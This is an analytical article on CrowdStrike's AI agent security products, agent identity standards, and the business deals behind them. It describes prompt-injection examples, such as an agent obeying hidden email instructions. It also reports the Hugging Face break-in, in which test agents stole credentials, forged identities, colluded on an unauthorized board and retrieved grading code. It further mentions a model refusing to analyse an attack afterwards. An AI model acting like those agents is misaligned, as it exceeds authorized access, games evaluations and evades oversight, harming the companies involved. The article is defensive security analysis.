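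CrowdStrike deals with AI agents' lack of accountability by linking each agent to a person. Its software infers an owner for every non-human identity from records such as who created it, and sends an alert when the owner leaves the company. This helps investigators by telling them whom to call, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarize her email, and the agent obeys instructions in a message from a stranger. The log will correctly show that the agent was acting for the manager, even though she asked only for a summary. Her office could make her approve every action, but NIST warns that people who get too many such requests start clicking "allow" without thinking.

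### Montenegro's objection

Montenegro thinks the harder problem is establishing what people intended. People authorize goals, he argued in September 2026, and "no runtime layer can reconstruct intent that was never recorded." His article is mostly about CrowdStrike. His firm, Futurum, discloses that it does or has done research and advisory work for many technology companies, including those mentioned in the article. He says he holds no shares in any of them.

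Suppose the manager tells the agent to win back customers who have stopped ordering. The agent reads old complaints, picks 30 people and emails each a 20 percent discount offer. It had permission to read the complaints and send the emails, but it is unclear whether anyone authorized the discount. The manager approved a goal and the agent worked out the rest, so even a perfect log of the agent's actions would include no approval to check the discount against.

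In his longer June 2026 paper, Montenegro limits the objection in two ways. Existing methods still largely work for the many current agents that act predictably. And if a company defines a goal precisely enough, it can judge afterwards whether each action fell within that goal.

The best reply builds on that second concession. If the problem is that nobody recorded the intent, companies can start recording it. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes delegating work to an agent with a stated purpose, scope, conditions and duration, and checking each step against them. When the system refuses a step, the agent uses the refusal to plan another route. CrowdStrike is preparing a modest version based on tickets, which record why somebody needed access. Kriz told BizTech that the company would connect its access decisions to ticketing systems such as ServiceNow and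 Jira, so that access could end as soon as a ticket closes.

This works for "refund order 4417" but much less well for "win back customers," where the written purpose would be as vague as the instruction. Montenegro is right that a tool can't fill in what the manager left out. But checking each action limits the damage even when nobody knows the agent's purpose. A rule capping discounts at 10 percent, for example, would have stopped the agent's offer. His objection counts against a promise of complete control, but he reports that CrowdStrike's identity team didn't make one. The team conceded that the industry still lacks the language to explain agents' authorization to customers.

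Montenegro also doubts that any one company will have a complete directory of agents. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each run their own, and controlling the directory helps them keep customers. In May 2026 a group led by the startup Zenity launched the Agent Control Standard, an open standard for checking agents' actions. Six days later Microsoft released an incompatible one with the same initials. Montenegro advises companies to treat losses as retailers treat shrinkage, keeping them below the level that would threaten the business and accepting that some will remain.

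### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies broadly support Kurtz's view that agents need their own identities, though not all of that support is independent of CrowdStrike. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards, published the paper by South and colleagues in October 2025. Its main criticism is that current systems can't distinguish a person's actions from those of an agent using that person's identity, according to Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025). The paper proposes a separate credential showing that the agent is acting on the person's behalf. One of its contributors, Atul Tulshibagwale, was then chief technology officer of SGNL, according to Security Informed. CrowdStrike agreed to buy SGNL three months later.

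NIST, which has no product to sell, largely agrees with CrowdStrike on the basics, which are separate identities, short-lived credentials, narrow rights and a link to a responsible person. But it sees the problem as less new. CrowdStrike says older identity systems "break the moment an agent acts on its own," while Fisher and Galluzzo argue that most of the trouble comes from ignoring practices that specialists have recommended for decades. They also argue that standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password, already cover many uses. A company could therefore do much of what Kurtz recommends with the identity software it already has. In September, NIST (2026) also finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse.

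The Decentralized Identity Foundation, another standards group, is closer to Montenegro's view. Its draft *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* warns that a credential may show that a system can perform a class of actions without recording the purposes or limits that came with the permission. A system can then stay within its credential and still do something its owner never agreed to.

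None of these bodies has settled how much access to give an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Booth and colleagues asked the public that question in a February 2026 paper, which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed it in October with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It has also published a summary of the responses and is still taking comments on the project (NIST, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

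## AI detection and response as a new kind of security product

Access rules limit what an agent can do, but a misled agent can still cause harm with the access it has. Kurtz proposes recording what each agent does and being ready to stop it, as companies already do with computers. In his September 26, 2025 post for CrowdStrike, he introduced AI detection and response (AIDR) as the successor to endpoint detection and response (EDR) and its offshoots. Ten days earlier, in its release on Pangea, CrowdStrike promised to transform AI security "just as EDR transformed endpoint security."

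The basic reasoning is sound. Prompt filters and identity checks both let some attacks through, so a company needs a way to notice and limit the damage. This argument is more modest than the promise of AI "without risk" and easier to defend.

### What carries over from EDR

Suppose the sales office's agent runs on the manager's laptop and follows the instruction in the hidden line of the stranger's email. Ordinary EDR would record that a program the manager had started connected to the customer database and then to the mail server. Both connections are normal. If the record also contains the manager's request, the text the agent read and each tool call, an analyst can see that the manager asked only for a summary, and that the agent queried the database just after reading that email. The analyst can then stop the agent and check whether other agents received the same message.

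This link between an agent's instructions and its effects on the machine is AIDR's main new feature. CrowdStrike argues that older tools can find AI programs or inspect single prompts, but weren't designed to connect an agent's activity with the system actions that follow.

Much of the rest of AIDR is endpoint detection and response (EDR). CrowdStrike's white paper *AIDR* says the company's existing sensor, the Falcon software on each device, already recorded the relevant behavior when agents became a security problem. Kurtz said at Guardian's launch that AI "hasn't changed the attack, it has changed its speed" (CrowdStrike). That fits awkwardly with the white paper's claim that AI requires "an entirely new security category." If the attacks are the same, AIDR is closer to an extension of EDR.

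### Where the comparison breaks down

A malicious program is usually malicious whoever runs it, so a security company can fingerprint a copy found at one customer and block it at all the others. Prompts, which CrowdStrike (2025) called "the new malware" in December, are harder to block this way because whether they are malicious can depend on who sends them. "Send me the details of our ten largest customers" is a reasonable request from a manager but an attack from a stranger, who can also reword it endlessly. CrowdStrike classifies attack techniques rather than sentences, and was tracking more than 180 techniques in December 2025 and more than 200 by July 2026. This should help against known ways of disguising an attack, but less against an attacker who tells a plausible lie.

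EDR also looks for suspicious sequences of events, and agents make many of those sequences routine. A programming agent starts command shells all day, reads files that contain passwords, and downloads software from servers it has never contacted before. The white paper reports that agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for CrowdStrike's threat hunters as people do. CrowdStrike presents this as evidence of a growing threat. But a lead is only something worth checking, so the figure could also mean that harmless agents keep triggering alarms that were designed before agents were in use.

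A misled agent may not do anything that looks wrong. CrowdStrike (2026) wrote in March that agents act "with behavior indistinguishable from legitimate user activity." The company meant this as a reason to buy its product, but it also makes the product's detection harder. If the actions look the same, the detector has to find the difference in the prompt or the context.

In one incident from the white paper, a company's agent was assigned to share project files with colleagues. It chose a public file-sharing service as the quickest way, which exposed the files to everyone. The incident involved no attacker and no malicious text to detect.

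CrowdStrike announced a tool for such cases in November 2026. According to Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*, it learns how each agent and the person behind it normally behave, and flags unusual behavior even when nobody has broken a rule. This could work well for an agent that answers delivery questions all day, but it will probably work less well for one that gets a new kind of task every morning, because much of its legitimate work will also look abnormal.

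Finally, some agents never run on the customer's machines. An agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, runs on Microsoft's servers, where the customer can't install a sensor. CrowdStrike monitors some of these agents by connecting to the services that run them, so what it can see depends partly on what each supplier makes available.

### Falcon AIDR

The first product, Falcon AIDR, became generally available on December 15, 2025. In its launch post, CrowdStrike (2025) listed several ways to install it:

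- extensions for the Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Atlas browsers, to monitor employees' use of AI tools
- code libraries for developers to build into their own applications
- connections to the gateways that some companies already use for AI traffic
- a proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools
- analysis of logs from Amazon's cloud

The product could block a prompt or remove confidential data from it at most of these points, but not through log analysis, because logs record events that have already happened. It also mapped which people, models and agents were using which tools. CrowdStrike justified this mapping by citing a survey in which 45 percent of employees said they used AI tools without telling their managers.

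This version mostly recorded conversations. If an agent wrote and ran a program, Falcon AIDR might have the request to run it, while the files the program opened would be in Falcon's endpoint records. CrowdStrike sent AIDR's findings to its log-analysis system, where an analyst could match them with the endpoint records.

### The move to the endpoint

In March 2026 CrowdStrike declared the endpoint "the epicenter for AI security." It extended prompt inspection to desktop programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor, and added a tool for finding AI software on devices. By the company's own count, its sensors had detected more than 1,800 AI applications, with nearly 160 million copies across its customers. These figures include all AI applications, not just agents.

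In the white paper, CrowdStrike wrote that protecting the prompt was enough when AI was only a chatbot that gave information, but "that era is over" and the main problem was now the agent. Kurtz had said in September 2025 that each prompt was an entry point, and as recently as that December the company had called prompts the new malware.

The change has a good technical reason. Programming agents such as Claude Code run commands and open files on a laptop, often with all of the user's permissions, and many of those actions never pass through a browser or a gateway. But the change was less abrupt than the white paper suggests. Agents could already use tools when CrowdStrike bought Pangea, Pangea's filters could check tool calls, and the product still detects malicious prompts. CrowdStrike is also strongest on endpoints, with sensors on what it says are hundreds of millions of devices. The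 white paper is unsigned, so the phrase is the company's rather than Kurtz's.

CrowdStrike also overstated what it already had. The white paper lists seven layers of AI to protect, including agents, and calls this "the coverage standard CrowdStrike meets today." But CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026), a July 15 post with nearly the same title, listed a live inventory of agents and the trace from prompt to system action under "What's Coming Next." Both were still in "pre-beta."

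### Falcon Guardian

CrowdStrike delivered those features on September 1, 2026, when it replaced Falcon AIDR with Falcon Guardian. "Pangea brought us AIDR," Michael Sentonas told SiliconANGLE, and Guardian extends it to agents' actions on the machine.

Guardian first lists the agents, including dormant ones, on Windows and macOS computers and records who installed each. It then links the user's prompt to the identity, tools and skills the agent used, and links those to the resulting changes on the computer. A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent a task. CrowdStrike calls the display of this chain the Agent Graph. If an agent sends a file to an unknown server, an analyst can trace the action back to the prompt or skill that led to it, then work forwards to see what else that prompt or skill affected.

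Administrators can also list the agents they allow, and Guardian blocks the others. This simple control doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. However, it can't stop an approved agent from following instructions in a stranger's email, so Guardian also has to detect attacks as they happen.

SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) reports that Falcon Guardian launched without the AI Gateway, a checkpoint for a company's AI traffic, and without a service in which CrowdStrike's analysts watch a customer's agents around the clock. Montenegro adds that automated attack testing was still planned, as were controls over which skills, models and MCP servers an agent may use. CrowdStrike had the gateway ready by early November.

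### The Hugging Face break-in

Kurtz discussed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face in his keynote at the conference where he launched Guardian. He said OpenAI's agents had stolen credentials, forged identities and gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. "The company was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense," he said, according to CRN. In his view, the agents were trying to pass a test, not do damage.

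The evaluator METR investigated the agents' side of the incident in August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. This supports Kurtz's view that they weren't trying to do damage, though his word "cheating" is a little too simple. METR's findings about motive don't establish how well Hugging Face's defenses worked, so they support the second half of his sentence less strongly.

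OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot," according to the Los Angeles Times (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on July 19 five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI, which operated the agents, therefore had a security problem too, but Kurtz's account concentrates on the victim of the break-in.

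Guardian is mainly for companies that run agents. Hugging Face was dealing with somebody else's agents, which an inventory of its own agents wouldn't have listed. For Hugging Face, the break-in was the kind of intrusion EDR already exists to catch. OpenAI was in the position of a Guardian customer, with many agents doing things nobody had approved. A record of each agent's actions and a fast way to stop them all would have been useful to OpenAI, if Guardian could cover the computers on which it ran the test.

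Kurtz also said that Hugging Face's monitoring detected the activity but "failed to raise enough alarms" for anyone to page the administrators. Hugging Face therefore had at least part of the record, but nobody judged in time that the events were connected and serious. This supports the case for better detection, but it is evidence against the idea that recording more will be enough. If a customer adds every prompt and tool call to its logs, its analysts will have more to go through.

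Kurtz himself concluded that the defenders lacked frontier AI, partly because, he said, when Hugging Face asked an AI model to analyze the attack afterwards, the model refused because its safeguards treated the request as dangerous. His solution was SafeMind, a system built with Nvidia in which one model, Red Tempest, attacks a digital replica of a customer's network while another, Blue Solano, closes the gaps it finds.

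Neither SafeMind nor a model built for defenders would necessarily have fixed the alarms, though SafeMind might have found the weaknesses before the agents did, and the defenders' model might not have refused to help afterwards. In *AI control plane emerges as George Kurtz details SafeMind* (Villamil, 2026), Kurtz says SafeMind was 52 percent better than the best frontier model at finding vulnerabilities and 98 percent cheaper "in our test." Montenegro confirms that such figures come from CrowdStrike's own evaluations. He adds that the most vivid cases so far have involved models misbehaving in tests as much as criminals using them, so the industry may be preparing for the wrong kind of attack.

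### The kill switch and the flight recorder

On November 3, 2026, in Barcelona, CrowdStrike added an "AI Kill Switch" to Guardian. "When you deploy agents with a kill switch, you stay in control," Kurtz said.

The first version of CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch only blocks an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). CrowdStrike said it would soon be able to end the agent's program on the device, but gave no date, and it was still developing containment across cloud systems, identities and browsers. *CrowdStrike 宣称能立即阻止失控 AI 智能体* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, describes a broader feature that stops an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. EconoTimes' narrower description is more likely to be right, because CrowdStrike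 (2026) summarized the feature as control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment.

An agent cut off from its model at the gateway can't choose its next step, but a program it has already started can keep running. The block also doesn't affect an agent that uses a model on the laptop itself or reaches one by a route outside the gateway. EDR's version of this control is stronger because it isolates the whole machine.

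AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, said that a person decides when to use the switch and can stop one agent or all of them. That is sensible, because stopping a company's agents by mistake could be expensive. But it is hard to reconcile with what Kurtz told an audience in September, that attacks now move so fast that "there's actually no time at all" to deal with them. Automatic rules will have to stop the fast incidents, though a person can still use the switch to limit a long one.

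CrowdStrike also announced that it would buy two startups. It is reportedly paying about $95 million for Dreadnode, which tests AI systems by attacking them, and about $400 million for Fiddler AI, more than the reported price of Pangea. Fiddler's technology will become a product called Falcon Observe, which Kurtz compared to "a flight recorder for every AI agent." He said it would explain what an agent did and, "more importantly, why."

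Guardian already traces what an agent did. Fiddler would add why the agent did it, which is harder to establish. A flight recorder stores measurements, but a model's explanation of its action is more text from the same model and may not describe what actually produced the action. Falcon Observe could still be valuable if it shows which inputs came before a decision and leaves the interpretation to people.

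### Buying a network company

On November 23 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares, nearly 170 times the reported price of Pangea. Zscaler's software checks whether each connection between users, agents and applications is allowed. The companies expect to complete the deal between August 2027 and January 2028, if regulators and Zscaler's shareholders approve.

In its Pangea release 14 months earlier, CrowdStrike had written that AI "doesn't live in the network" but in cloud systems, on endpoints and behind identities, all of which the company already protected. As late as September 2026, it called the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility."

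Kurtz explained in CrowdStrike's announcement that the network used to connect people to places and "now it connects agents to data." On a call with analysts, he gave the example of an agent that takes sensitive data from a laptop and sends it to an unauthorized model. Falcon would detect the activity on the device, and Zscaler would track where the data went. The result would be "one detection, one decision, and one kill switch," according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike’s ‘Watershed’ Zscaler Acquisition Deal*.

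The two positions are compatible. An agent can run on a laptop and do damage over a network connection, a distinction that Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, made in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026). Zscaler could also help with agents on machines that have no Falcon sensor. But CrowdStrike used to present the network's limits as a reason to choose its own approach, and it is now paying far more for network security than it has paid for all the AI startups it has bought.

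The deal also has commercial reasons. About 8,000 of Zscaler's customers don't yet buy from CrowdStrike. Kelly (2026), in *Zscaler was the biggest network asset still for sale*, reports that CrowdStrike had few network companies left to choose from and that the purchase may fill the last gap in its platform. The companies already share more than 2,000 customers and 16 technical integrations, so some of the benefits to AI security were available without a merger. Kurtz replies that a single company can combine the products' data and plans instead of just connecting separate products, as a partnership does.

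### Demand and effectiveness

Kurtz often points to sales. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era*, reports that he said in August that growth in AIDR's recurring revenue had "nearly tripled" from the previous quarter. By November, Guardian had passed $100 million a year. That is fast for a new product, but it is less than 2 percent of CrowdStrike's revenue at its summer rate of $1.47 billion a quarter. Kurtz also told CNBC that customers had asked Anthropic to work with CrowdStrike before they would deploy its products.

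These figures show that companies are worried about agents and trust CrowdStrike, but they don't measure how many attacks Guardian stops. They are still some evidence that the product works, because the buyers are mostly security professionals, who often try a product on their own systems before paying for it. But successful injections can go unnoticed, so even a careful customer may not know what the product missed. Falcon AIDR has also been on sale for less than a year, so few customers have had to decide whether to renew.

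Independent tests would be better evidence, but CrowdStrike cited none in its launch announcements for Falcon AIDR and Guardian, and gave no detection or false-alarm rates. By December 2025, it had replaced the "up to 99 percent" in the Pangea announcement with "high detection efficacy". Tests of prompt filters are not enough to judge Guardian, which is supposed to catch attacks that get past a filter.

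The research organization MITRE runs public evaluations of EDR products in which its staff imitate known attackers and record what each product detects. A similar test for AIDR would run agents on realistic office work for several weeks, hide injections in some of their emails and files, and measure how many harmful actions the product stopped before they finished. It would also have to count how often the product interrupted legitimate work, because an agent that stops every hour for a false alarm isn't much use.

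### The risk of relying on one vendor

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The sensor tried to read a 21st input value when it had only 20, and because part of it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows itself. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Customers, investors and competitors then questioned CrowdStrike's resilience (theCUBE Research, 2025).

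Security software that has enough access to see everything on a machine can also break it. In its July 2026 post, CrowdStrike advertised that AIDR would use "the same kernel-level sensor" to watch agents. AIDR also adds new ways for a mistake to spread, because an analyst can block a skill on every device at once or shut down all of a company's AI. If a rule is wrong, or an attacker gets into the console, those controls could stop the whole business. If CrowdStrike completes the Zscaler deal, many customers will also depend on it for their network connections.

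CrowdStrike has responded to part of this. Montenegro reports that the company is redesigning its sensor to rely less on kernel code, in line with a platform Microsoft began building after the outage. He approves of the work but notes that the industry had to make this change anyway and that much of the redesign was still in private preview in September.

Kurtz also argues that using many vendors has drawbacks. "Customers don't want four platforms," he said in 2025. For AIDR he has a point, since attacks can go unnoticed in the gaps between products, and tracing an attack from a prompt to a stolen file is much easier when one system holds all the records.

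A customer can get much of that benefit without giving CrowdStrike control of everything. The kill switch works with other companies' gateways, so a customer could keep its AI traffic on a separate system. The customer could also test new sensor versions and blocking rules on a few machines first, and keep a way to restart its agents that doesn't depend on CrowdStrike's console.
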